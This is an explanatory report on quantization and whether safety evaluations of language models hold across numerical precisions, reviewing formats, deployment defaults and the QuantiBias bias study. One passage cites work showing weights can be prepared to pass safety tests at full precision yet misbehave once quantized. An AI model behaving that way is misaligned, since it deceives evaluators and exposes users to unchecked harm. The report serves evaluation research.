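# Whether to repeat safety evaluations of language models at every numerical precision users run

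## Numerical precision and what a safety evaluation measures

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers, called weights, which are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. Numerical precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each weight and for the intermediate results it computes from them. Using fewer bits makes a model smaller and cheaper to run but requires rounding the numbers, which engineers call quantization.

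In a common case, a developer trains a chat model in BF16, a 16-bit format, tests whether it refuses harmful requests, and publishes the weights. Somebody else converts them to 4 bits, and a user runs that copy on a laptop. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, describes this as the usual situation on phones and laptops. Third parties often make the copies with a single command, and anyone who checks a copy usually tests only its capabilities. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, observe that evaluators typically test one precision. The user therefore talks to a model that nobody has tested for safety in that form. Do the developer's results still hold for that copy? If they may not, which of the many copies in circulation should an auditor test again?

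In this report, a build is a copy of a model in one number format, made by one quantization method. The reference precision is the format in which the developer evaluated the model, usually BF16. A precision configuration includes the build, the formats of the model's temporary data, and the software and hardware that do the computing.

### How number formats divide their bits

A floating-point format works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits select a power of two, and the fraction bits locate the number between that power and the next. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits give finer steps.

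"16-bit" can refer to either BF16 or FP16, which differ in range and precision. FP32, the 32-bit format, has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. BF16 keeps all 8 exponent bits but has only 7 fraction bits. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, so its steps are eight times finer than BF16's, but it cannot hold a number much above 65,000. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the dominance of BF16 in training to its range, which protects against values that grow too large or shrink to zero.

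FP8 has two layouts, E4M3 and E5M2, named after their numbers of exponent and fraction bits. In *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) recommended E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients, which matter only in training. Integer formats have no exponent. INT8 has 256 evenly spaced steps, which a separately stored scale converts into real values. A 4-bit format has 16 codes, which INT4 spaces evenly and FP4 spaces more widely farther from zero.

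| Format | Exponent bits | Remaining bits after the sign | Next value above 1 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.0000001 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 1.0078 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 1.00098 | 65,504 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 1.25 | 57,344 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 1.125 | 448 |
| INT8 | none | 7 | 2 | 127, times the scale |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 6, times the scale |
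| INT4 | none | 3 | 2 | 7, times the scale |

### One weight in four bits

Sixteen codes are too few to cover all the weights of a layer at once. Quantization software therefore splits the weights into small groups and stores a scale for each group. *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) evaluates formats including MXFP4, in which 32 weights share one 8-bit scale that must be a power of two.

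Take a group whose largest weight is 0.70, and follow another weight in it, 0.33. The conversion procedure in that paper runs as follows:

1. Find the largest power of two that does not exceed 0.70. This is 0.5.
2. Divide it by 4, the largest power of two that FP4 can represent. The result, 0.125, is the group's scale.
3. Divide the weight by the scale: 0.33 / 0.125 = 2.64.
4. Round to the nearest FP4 value. The available magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so 2.64 becomes 3.

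When the model runs, the computer multiplies 3 by 0.125 and gets 0.375, which is 0.045 more than the original weight. BF16 would have stored the original to within 0.001.

INT4 with a freely chosen scale gives a different result. The scale is now 0.70 / 7 = 0.10, so the weight becomes 3.3 steps, which rounds to 3. The computer recovers 0.30, which is 0.03 less than the original weight. Two 4-bit builds of the same model can thus shift the same weight in opposite directions. Over whole models, the errors are nearly unrelated. Kaya compared the rounding errors of MXFP4 and an ordinary integer 4-bit build in two small chat models. On a measure of direction where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the median values were 0.11 and 0.07.

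The scales also take up space. *MXCode* (2026) gives the storage per weight as the bits per element plus the scale's bits divided by the group size. For MXFP4 this is 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits. NVFP4, Nvidia's variant, uses groups of 16, so it needs 4.5. A model with seven billion weights shrinks from 14 gigabytes in BF16 to about 4. NVFP4's scale is a rounded 8-bit number, and *Four Over Six* (2025) points out that an error in it affects every value in the group.

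The number of bits per weight poorly predicts how much a conversion will degrade a model. Micikevicius and colleagues converted a 6.7-billion-weight language model from 16 bits to two 8-bit formats and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity was 8.51 at 16 bits, 10.29 in INT8 and 8.41 in FP8. The INT8 version used a single scale for each array of activations. When Rouhani and colleagues later gave each group of 32 values its own scale, INT8 matched FP32 to within the standard deviation on every task they tried with a 175-billion-weight model.

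### What gets rounded, and by what method

A serving system can round activations and the key-value cache as well as weights, and each can have its own format. Activations are the intermediate values that the network computes for each token. The key-value cache stores attention data for earlier tokens so that the system need not recompute it. *ZYFA* (2026), a study of attention software on AMD chips, examines programs that store these keys and values in FP8, with one scale for the keys and another for the values.

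A build that its maker calls "4-bit" often has 4-bit weights but activations at much higher precision, and the precision of the activations can greatly affect accuracy. Rouhani and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, an open language model, on predicting the last word of a passage. It got 73.6% right in FP32, 67.5% with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and 55.7% with both at 4 bits.

The timing of the rounding also matters. Post-training quantization rounds a finished model, sometimes after calibration, which means running a small sample of text through the model to choose good scales. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding while training continues, so that the weights adapt to the coarse format. The same authors tried each approach on ResNet-50, an image classifier that scores 77.4% in FP32. In MXFP4, it scored 42.4% after plain conversion, 70.0% with a calibrated post-training method,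 and 74.9% after a short period of quantization-aware training. Only the method differed between these three results, though an image classifier is not a chat model.

Most of the builds discussed in later sections come from a few post-training methods. Round-to-nearest simply moves each weight to the closest available value. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far. AWQ uses calibration text to find the weights multiplied by the largest activations, then rescales them before rounding to reduce their error. GGUF is the file format that llama.cpp reads, but the name also refers to llama.cpp's family of quantization schemes. One of these schemes, Q4_K_M, gives some parts of a model more bits than others and averaged 5.00 bits per weight in Kaya's builds.

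### From a rounding error to a different answer

At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, the usual choice when evaluators want repeatable results, the software picks the token with the highest score. A reply to a harmful request may start with "I", as in "I can't help with that", or with "Sure", followed by a compliant answer. Wang and colleagues treat the first generated token as determining whether the model refuses or complies.

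Suppose "I" scores 18.05 and "Sure" scores 17.98. If these were the only candidates, their probabilities would be about 52% and 48%. Greedy decoding picks "I", and the model refuses. Suppose 4-bit rounding then lowers the score of "I" by 0.10 and raises that of "Sure" by 0.05. The scores become 17.95 and 18.03, and the model complies. The token changes because the errors shift the gap by 0.15, more than the original gap of 0.07. If the gap had been 2, the same errors would not have changed the token. Errors of the opposite sign would have widened the lead of "I", and on a prompt where "Sure" was narrowly ahead, they would have turned compliance into refusal.

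The gap can vanish even without a 4-bit build. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so both of the original scores round to 18.0 and the software has to break the tie. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a 1.1-billion-weight model on 100 maths problems in BF16 and again in FP16. The outputs differed on 59 problems, and in 30 of those the two leading scores were exactly tied at the measured step. Where the outputs agreed, the median gap was about 5.9.

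In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report the probabilities of two competing tokens. In one BF16 run, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first lead, of nearly six percentage points, corresponds to a score difference of 0.125, the smallest difference BF16 can represent between scores from 16 to 32.

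Once rounding changes which token scores highest, the two replies seldom become the same again. The software appends the chosen token to the text, and the scores of all later tokens depend on it, so one reply can continue a refusal while the other continues an offer of help. When the software samples tokens at random instead of taking the highest-scoring one, rounding changes the probability of each possible opening.

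However, different text does not always mean different behaviour, and how much a change in wording matters depends on what the evaluator scores. Du and colleagues also compared BF16 with FP16 on a programming benchmark. One 3-billion-weight model wrote identical text at both precisions for only 26.2% of the problems, but its programs got the same pass or fail result for 97.6% of them. On maths problems, the same model's final answer changed between right and wrong in 19% of cases.

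### What the evaluations score

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can do something harmful, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or guiding work with a pathogen. The evaluator tries to get the model's best performance, and the score is the share of tasks it solves.

Refusal tests use a fixed list of harmful requests and report the share the model declines, called the refusal rate. Evaluators often add harmless requests that look suspicious, to check whether the model refuses too much. Kaya used 562 harmful requests, 400 jailbreak prompts (requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards) and 250 safe prompts. Reading every reply at that scale is impractical, so a second language model usually labels them, and it makes errors. Kaya's labelling model agreed with a human reader on 78% to 90% of replies, depending on the model under test.

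Open-ended bias tests have the model write free text, such as letters of recommendation for people from different groups, and compare the results. The score depends on the whole text, so a divergence halfway through a reply can change it even if the model never refuses.

In red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. This produces a set of attacks that succeeded on one build, and an attack that barely works there may depend on a gap so narrow that rounding can close or reverse it.

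### Churn and shift

Two numbers describe how a safety label changes between builds. Churn is the share of test prompts whose label differs, in either direction. Shift is the net difference in the rate. Suppose an evaluator sends ten harmful requests to a BF16 model and to its 4-bit build:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses | complies | complies | complies |
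| 4-bit | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses | complies | complies | refuses | complies | complies |

The labels of prompts 6, 7 and 8 differ, so churn is 30%. The refusal rate falls from 70% to 60%, a shift of −10 percentage points. If the 4-bit build had also refused prompt 9, churn would have been 40% and the shift zero. An auditor who compared only the refusal rates would then have concluded that nothing had changed.

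Published results do not always distinguish a change in the overall refusal rate from changes in the responses to individual requests. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B refused 37.3% of harmful medical requests in FP16 and 30.7% in INT4, and concludes that about one in six requests refused at FP16 gets an answer at INT4. The two rates support that figure only as a minimum. The true share would be higher if the model also refused some requests at INT4 that it had answered at FP16, because those refusals would offset part of the drop in the overall rate.

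Averaging over models can hide changes in the same way. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) finds that small models refused on average 18.6% of safe prompts in FP16 and 19.1% at 4 bits. But the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-0.5B rose by 22.4 percentage points, while that of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B fell by 15.2.

A developer who publishes a refusal rate needs to know the shift in that rate, while churn matters to anyone who relies on the model to decline a particular request. Some churn appears even between builds with the same refusal rate.

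## Which precision settings users run, and why

Auditors need to know which builds people use to decide which ones to retest. Cost explains much of users' choice of precision. A model whose weights are stored at lower precision needs fewer chips and usually answers faster when it serves one user at a time.

### Memory and speed

For each new token of a reply, the chip has to read the weights from memory again. When it serves a single request, this reading takes longer than the arithmetic. *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage as memory-bound. Computation is typically the limit in the earlier stage, when the model processes the whole prompt at once.

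A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, 70 GB at 8 bits, and 39 GB at NVFP4's 4.5 bits. If the hardware reads 3,000 GB per second, reading the 16-bit weights once per token takes 47 milliseconds, which caps the speed at about 21 tokens per second. Reading the 4.5-bit weights takes 13 milliseconds, which raises the limit to about 76 tokens per second.

Many 4-bit builds are somewhat larger than this because their makers leave parts of the model at higher precision. Vontra's *Nex-N2.5 mini · MLX 4bit*, a build for Apple computers, averages 4.649 bits per weight, which would come to 41 GB for 70 billion weights. The documentation for Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, shows a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model occupying 42 GB once loaded. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) lists these file sizes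 for a 27-billion-weight model: 54.06 GB in BF16, 28.73 GB in Q8_0 (llama.cpp's 8-bit scheme) and 16.59 GB in Q4_K_M.

Memory also determines how many chips an operator has to rent. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 GB. Kurtić and colleagues ran a 70-billion-weight model on two H100s in BF16, and on one in FP8 or with INT4 weights. They timed a code-completion task with 256 tokens of input and 1,024 of output, one request at a time:

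| Format | H100s | Seconds per request | Requests per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2 | 31.3 | 18 |
| FP8 weights and activations | 1 | 32.8 | 33 |
| INT4 weights, 16-bit activations | 1 | 28.6 | 38 |

For a model with 405 billion weights, INT4 reduced the number of chips from 16 to 4.

A busy server handles many requests together, so each reading of the weights serves all of them and the speed of arithmetic matters more. INT4 weights then lose some of their advantage, because the chip still multiplies in 16 bits, whereas with an FP8 build it can multiply in 8. On four H100s, the same model completed 3.5 code-completion requests per second in BF16, 5.9 with INT4 weights and 6.9 in FP8. On these figures, a company with heavy traffic has reason to choose 8 bits rather than the 4 that make sense on a laptop.

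The prices date from 2024, and all five authors worked at Red Hat, which sells software for serving models. Neither fact affects the memory calculations. In the study, the INT4 builds kept an average of 99.36% of the BF16 score across three model sizes on one set of standard benchmarks, so an operator who watches only capability scores would see little reason to stay at 16 bits.

Long conversations also need memory for the key-value cache. A model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for every token needs about 328 kilobytes per token at 2 bytes per number. A conversation of 100,000 tokens then needs 33 GB, nearly as much as the 4.5-bit weights. FP8 halves that. According to *Quantized KV Cache*, in the documentation for the open-source serving engine SGLang, NVFP4 fits 3.56 times as many tokens into the same memory as BF16, which would reduce the 33 GB to about 9 GB.

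### What data-centre chips can compute

A chip supports a format natively if its circuits can multiply numbers in that format directly. Storage is less demanding, because software can keep numbers in a narrow format and convert them to a wider one just before multiplying. NVIDIA's *Quantization*, a guide to the company's own serving engine, TensorRT-LLM, lists the formats that the engine supports on each generation of chips:

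| Nvidia generation | FP8 weights and activations | NVFP4 and MXFP4 | 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations | FP8 cache | NVFP4 cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (e.g. A100) | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Ada Lovelace (e.g. L40S) | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Hopper (e.g. H100) | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Blackwell, data centre (e.g. B200) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Blackwell, workstation and consumer | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

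A "no" can mean that the software doesn't support a precision even though the chip has the circuits for it. Where the key-value cache is marked "yes", the chip may only be able to store values at that precision, not compute with them natively. For example, TensorRT-LLM can store the cache in FP8 on Ampere chips, which have no native FP8 arithmetic.

A chip that lacks hardware support for a number format can often still run a build stored in that format. *Supported Hardware*, from an older edition of the documentation for vLLM, another open-source engine, lists FP8 computation on Ada, Hopper and AMD chips but not on Ampere. On Ampere chips, a routine called Marlin expands the stored FP8 weights to 16 bits and multiplies them by 16-bit activations. The same FP8 build, designed for 8-bit activations, therefore runs with 8-bit activations on an H100 (Hopper) and 16-bit activations on an A100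 (Ampere). A safety test on one of these chips doesn't cover the precision configuration a user gets on the other.

A precision setting can also lose support on new hardware. Red Hat's *Supported AI accelerator model quantization formats* lists INT8 as available in vLLM from Turing to Hopper but not on data-centre Blackwell chips, and recommends FP8 or NVFP4 there. An operator who moves an INT8 service in vLLM from A100s to B200s therefore has to switch to a build in another format, and any safety results for the INT8 build no longer describe what users get.

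The same precision setting can use different arithmetic on different GPUs. For example, TensorRT-LLM has an FP8 mode that gives each block of values its own scale. That scale is a 32-bit number on Hopper and an 8-bit power of two on data-centre Blackwell. NVIDIA calls the two recipes "slightly different".

There is less public documentation for other manufacturers' chips. AMD's Quark tool can quantize weights, activations and the cache, and AMD describes how to run the resulting FP8 models on its Instinct chips. Quark also produces INT8, INT4 and the MX formats, including MXFP4, but a given chip may not be able to multiply in every format the tool produces. For Google's TPUs, vLLM's older hardware table lists INT8 but not FP8. The table reflects what vLLM supported at the time, so it doesn't show which formats newer TPUs can use.

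Two operators can both tell vLLM to use an FP8 cache and get different arithmetic, depending on the chip and the version of vLLM. For Amazon's Trainium 2 and 3 chips, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a method that stores the cache and computes attention in FP8. But AWS's version of vLLM implements only the storage, and computes attention in BF16. On Nvidia chips, vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache* specifies that FlashAttention 3, a widely used attention program, computes in FP8 when the cache is stored in FP8, and rounds the queries, another set of values, to FP8 as well.

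### What the software chooses

Engines for data centres accept many formats. vLLM's *Quantization* lists INT4, INT8, FP8 and GGUF, along with builds made with AMD's, Nvidia's and several independent tools. These engines normally run a build in its published format, so the operator's choice of build determines the precision of the weights.

Programs for personal computers more often choose the format for the user. If a user asks llama.cpp to fetch a model from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights, without naming a format, it downloads Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format, or the first file in the repository if that is missing, according to Debian's *llama-server* manual. Ollama users who download from the site also get Q4_K_M by default. If it is missing, Hugging Face says, the system picks "one reasonable quant type" instead. Someone who types only a model's name will therefore usually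 get a 4-bit build.

Other desktop programs let users choose the precision, but defaults and examples still influence the choice. In LM Studio, a user can request a particular level by adding a suffix such as "@Q6_K", as Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* shows. On Apple computers, many people use MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips. One MLX conversion tool leaves quantization off by default, but once a user turns it on, the tool rounds weights to 4 bits in groups of 64, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify. MLX Community, a group that publishes ready-made conversions, uses a 4-bit model in its first example for newcomers.

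| Software | Weights, if the user names no format | Key-value cache by default |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | as published | the model's own format |
| SGLang | as published | the model's own format, usually BF16 |
| TensorRT-LLM | as published | as the build specifies |
| llama.cpp, fetching from Hugging Face | Q4_K_M if available | FP16 |
| Ollama, fetching from Hugging Face | Q4_K_M if available | FP16 |

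The cache column shows the default in most software, which an operator can change without changing the build. llama.cpp accepts nine formats for the keys and the same nine for the values. Ollama has a single cache setting for every model on the server, so the administrator of a shared machine chooses for all its users. In TensorRT-LLM, an operator can turn on an FP8 cache even if the build's maker left it off. People who use the model through a website don't see the cache setting, and the build's name doesn't include it.

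Cache precision can greatly affect accuracy. SGLang's documentation reports preliminary tests of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with three cache formats. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, accuracy was 75% with a 16-bit cache, 77% with FP8 and 35% with FP4. On easier school maths problems, it was about 92% with all three formats, so an operator who tested only those would have missed the drop. These tests measure capability, not safety, and the AIME scores are noisy because there are only 30 problems, but a few unlucky answers can't explain a fall of 40 percentage points. SGLang labels its FP4 cache experimental.

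An FP8 cache also needs scales. If neither the build nor the operator supplies them, SGLang sets them all to 1.0 and warns of possible accuracy problems. vLLM does the same unless the operator asks for calibration. Two services that advertise FP8 caches may therefore round the same values differently.

The software also chooses kernels, the low-level routines that do the multiplication. *Open Source Model Quantization Strategies* (2026), a survey on a personal blog, lists Marlin as the kernel for one type of 4-bit build in one engine and FlashInfer for the same type in another. Blagojevich and Sunderland found a less visible case in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. For one type of layer, the library tries three implementations in order and uses the first it can load, which depends on what other packages are installed. The version they used did not report which one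 it had loaded. llama.cpp decides by default how many of a model's layers to place on the graphics chip, so two people with the same file may run it on different mixtures of processors.

### Evidence of actual use

Public sources record labels, downloads and installations, but not how many conversations take place at each precision.

API marketplaces provide the evidence closest to actual use. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to competing companies that host the same models. OpenRouter's *PublicEndpointQuantization* lists the labels that a host's copy can carry: int4, int8, fp4, fp6, fp8, fp16, bf16, fp32 and "unknown", for hosts that do not disclose their precision. Developers can restrict their requests to certain labels, as Genkit's *OpenRouter plugin* documents. Otherwise, OpenRouter's ordinary load balancing chooses the host, and an application may get several precisions under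 one model name. The list shows that hosts can offer low-precision copies, but not how much traffic each label receives. A single label also cannot give separate formats for the weights, activations and cache.

Quantized copies make up a large share of uploads to Hugging Face. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) classifies about 69% of 15,287 releases as quantized and about 30% as fine-tuned, meaning trained further for some purpose. It cautions that about 71% of publishers did not state what kind of variant they had released. Counting quantized models has remained difficult because the site has no single field that marks them, so *Learning From the Best* (2026) had to search names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit".

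Uploads are also weak evidence of demand, since a publisher can produce a whole range of formats with a script. *PRISM* (2026) used seven GGUF repositories, most of which offered six levels from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, which uses roughly 2 to 3 bits per weight. Perhaps hardly anybody runs the smallest of these files.

Downloads are a better measure of demand, and *EvoCache* (2026) used them to rank models in an audit of the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on 22 August 2026. Of the 100 most-downloaded models, 61 came from at least two independent publishers, and these accounted for about 75% of the downloads. The audit also compared copies of the same model in the same format from different publishers. In 724 of 738 such groups, no two publishers shared an identical file. A label such as "Q4_K_M" therefore usually refers to several files. These files may still contain the same weights,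 because they can differ only in their descriptive text. But the weights can also differ if the publishers used different calibration text.

*The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open models, describes known faults in download counts. A company can download a model once and serve it to many users, while automated software tests can download a small model repeatedly. Hugging Face counts also leave out downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope. The report nonetheless finds that the available usage data correlate strongly with Hugging Face downloads, which supports using downloads to compare models or model families. Downloads may be less reliable for comparing formats, because a large host that downloads an FP8 build once may answer more requests than thousands of people who each download a 4-bit file.

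Counts of Ollama servers add some weight to the case that people run 4-bit builds on private machines. *Silent Brothers*, an investigation by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*. The scan could not see computers behind a home router or company firewall, so the number of installations must be higher. The count does not establish which precision the servers use, but Ollama's defaults favour 4 bits, and the 42 GB in its own example is too small for a 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits. Blagojevich and Sunderland call Q8_0 and Q4_K_M the 8-bit and 4-bit formats that most local users run. They offer no usage data for this, though Ollama's defaults make it plausible for Q4_K_M.

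There is even less data on the precision of models inside phone apps and web pages. *EvoCache* tested ways of delivering small models to web browsers, using files from 89 megabytes to 1.2 gigabytes in formats from Q3_K_M to Q8_0. Those files show what fits on such devices. However, once a developer packages a model with an app, its users no longer appear in Hugging Face's counts, and the developer may have converted it to a format that nobody else publishes.

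The largest gap concerns closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers do not release the weights, so outsiders cannot count files or inspect settings. These companies have as much financial incentive to lower precision as any other host, but that is not evidence that a particular company has done so, or in which format. Since these services have very large audiences, the precision used in a great many conversations, perhaps most, is not public.

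### Possible, offered and heavily used

Arguments about what to test involve three sets of configurations. One is every possible configuration, meaning any that some combination of build, engine and chip will run. This set is very large, since llama.cpp's nine cache formats alone allow 81 pairings of key and value formats for every build. Many of those pairings may have no users.

A configuration is offered if a publisher or host makes it available to others. Examples include Q2_K files on Hugging Face and the labelled endpoints on OpenRouter. An auditor can list many of these configurations from public pages, but hosts seldom mention their cache settings and kernels.

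For open models on personal computers, Q4_K_M under llama.cpp or Ollama is the setting most likely to handle a large share of conversations, because it is the default. Busy hosts plausibly use FP8 on Hopper and Blackwell chips, because it lowers costs and the hardware supports it, but no traffic figures confirm this. Only the companies that run closed models know which settings those models use most.

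The cost of testing every possible configuration is therefore a poor reason not to test the few that most people use. Even for a single configuration, such as Q4_K_M under Ollama, an auditor has to decide whether files from different publishers count as the same build, because a popular model typically has three publishers on Hugging Face.

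## The case for evaluating every build that reaches users

The strictest answer to the auditor's problem is to test every build that people use, including each publisher's version of Q4_K_M if the weights differ. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A safety evaluation is evidence about the artefact that the evaluator tested, meaning one set of weights run in one way.
2. Quantization turns that artefact into a different one.
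3. Nobody can reliably predict what the difference will do to the model's safety.
4. Each build that reaches users therefore needs its own evaluation.

Hardly anyone disputes step 2, since rounding changes nearly every weight. Step 1 is also true, but it proves less than it seems to, because evaluators always draw conclusions about things they have not tested. For example, they send a model a few hundred harmful requests to learn how it will treat the many others that users may send. Applying a BF16 result to a 4-bit build is the same kind of extrapolation, and it is reasonable if the two builds behave alike. If 4-bit rounding always lowered the refusal rate by two percentage points, a developer could still test only the BF16 build and subtract two points from the result. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 3.

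Some evidence suggests that quantization's effect on safety is hard to predict. Kaya found that two 4-bit builds can have nearly unrelated rounding errors, so a good result for one is limited evidence about the other. Capability scores can't replace safety tests, because *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) describes builds that still passed quality checks after their refusals had collapsed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models* that systematic safety evaluations of quantized models are urgently needed. Egashira and colleagues (2024), cited in Ferrara's *QuantiBias* (2026), also showed that a publisher can deliberately prepare weights that pass safety tests at full precision but misbehave once quantized.

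### Ferrara's three requests

Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, put the argument to a policy audience in August 2026, in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*. He writes that "an evaluation is only valid for the artifact it was run on". A certificate that omits the precision may therefore describe a model that no user has. He asks for three things:

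- Evaluators should test quantized builds again for bias in open-ended answers, as well as for refusal and the other usual checks.
- Evaluation reports should record the precision and configuration of the model tested.
- Test suites used for certification should include long open-ended answers in more than one language.

Only the first request requires anyone to repeat tests, and only those for open-ended bias. The second takes almost no effort and would help even if developers tested only once, because users could check whether their build was the one tested.

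In *QuantiBias*, the study behind Ferrara's article, precision labels overstate how much a build has been compressed, by 11 to 40%. The "4-bit" build of his main model, for example, stores 5.235 bits per weight. The article says the opposite, that labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14, but that factor is roughly how much smaller the builds are than the BF16 original.

### What QuantiBias tested

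Ferrara mainly studied Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, in BF16 and in smaller builds down to 1.128 bits per weight. He repeated part of the work on Google's Gemma-4-31B and compared 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit builds of five smaller models from different families.

The central test used 320 open-ended requests in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, covering 13 social categories such as religion, age and disability. Most of the requests are ordinary. In one, a landlord wants a polite message to tenants who are behind on rent, and mentions that some are students and others middle-aged. The test checks whether the model adds an unrequested generalization about either group. Ferrara switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering, and sampled six answers to each request from every Qwen build in the main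 comparison.

Three other language models acted as judges. Qwen3-8B scored everything because it was fast, but it belongs to the same family as the main model tested. Claude Sonnet-5 and Gemini-2.5-pro, which come from other companies, served as independent checks, and Claude scored the whole range of Qwen builds.

As controls, Ferrara ran the kinds of test that developers usually report: refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal of safe ones, and a multiple-choice test called BBQ, in which the model should avoid a stereotyped answer when the question gives too little information. He also measured general knowledge. The results for Qwen3.6-27B were:

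| Measure | BF16 | "4-bit" (5.24 bits) | "2-bit" (2.79 bits) | "1-bit" (1.13 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses direct harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Refuses safe requests | 33.2% | 33.0% | 33.4% | 34.0% |
| Avoids the stereotype in BBQ | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| General knowledge | 94.7% | 95.2% | 93.4% | 87.7% |
| Open-ended stereotypes, Qwen3-8B as judge | no figure | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
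| Open-ended stereotypes, Claude as judge | no figure | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |

Scores on the three safety controls changed by less than one percentage point, even in a build whose general knowledge score had fallen by seven points. An auditor who relied on those controls would have passed every build, but Claude judged that about 24 to 27% of the open-ended answers contained a stereotype.

The stable controls are slightly less reassuring than they look. The refusal figures cover only direct requests, which this model nearly always refuses, and not the jailbreak versions that Ferrara's suite also included. They are also overall rates, which show little net shift but don't measure how many individual responses changed. Ferrara cites Rath and Maliakkal, who found that 3-bit quantization produced stereotyped answers to 6 to 21% of the BBQ questions that a model had previously answered without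 bias, and Hua and colleagues, who found that such changes often cancel out in the total.

### Whether compression made the model more biased

The measured rise in stereotyped answers depends on which model judges them. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the share of stereotyped answers nearly doubled between the 4-bit and 1-bit builds. With Claude as the judge, it rose by about three points between 4 and 2 bits and then stayed level. Ferrara therefore calls the rise provisional.

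There is reason to trust Claude more than Qwen3-8B, because on a separate sample of 160 answers, Claude and Gemini agreed 85% of the time, while Qwen3-8B's scores were uncorrelated with those of either. The evidence for a steady rise on this test comes mainly from Qwen3-8B, which has the least support of the three judges.

The study's examples don't resolve the disagreement. Ferrara lists 48 prompts on which the 1-bit build produced a stereotype at least once and the 4-bit build never did. Selecting prompts this way guarantees that the 1-bit build looks worse, and the study has no matching list of prompts on which the 1-bit build looked better. An independent judge rated how harmful the 48 answers were and found no biased content in 10 of them.

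Even the more serious examples vary widely. In one, the 1-bit build's output includes the claim that history shows Jews are inclined towards accumulation. In another, a user asks for a speech praising the dedication of colleagues from Bolivia and Ecuador, and the output is a speech about their dedication, creativity and team spirit. Many readers would not call the second answer a stereotype, so the figure of one in four depends partly on how strict the judge is.

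A second benchmark, CEB, gives better evidence that builds can differ. In this test, models continue texts, and none of the prompts come from the first test. Between the 4-bit and 2-bit builds of Qwen3.6-27B, the share of continuations judged biased rose from 3.5% to 21.9% when Qwen3-8B was the judge, and from 13.5% to 23.0% when Claude was. With about 960 answers per build, chance would rarely produce gaps this large. An auditor who tested only the 4-bit build would have underestimated the bias of the 2-bit build. However, 2-bit builds probably have few users.

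### The missing baseline

Neither open-ended test has a published score for the BF16 model. Ferrara warns that a compressed model can pass every test and reach users "measurably more biased", but showing this requires measuring the original model. The BF16 model may produce unprompted stereotypes in a quarter of its answers too.

Results from the five smaller models weakly suggest that stereotyping rates stay about the same at lower precision. Claude found stereotypes in 20 to 30% of answers in every family at both 8 bits and 2 bits, and no family showed a clear change between the two. The 8-bit builds should be fairly close to the originals. But Claude scored only 60 answers per build, so each rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and a substantial change could have gone unnoticed. Ferrara estimates that settling the question for each family would take between several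 hundred and more than a thousand prompts per build.

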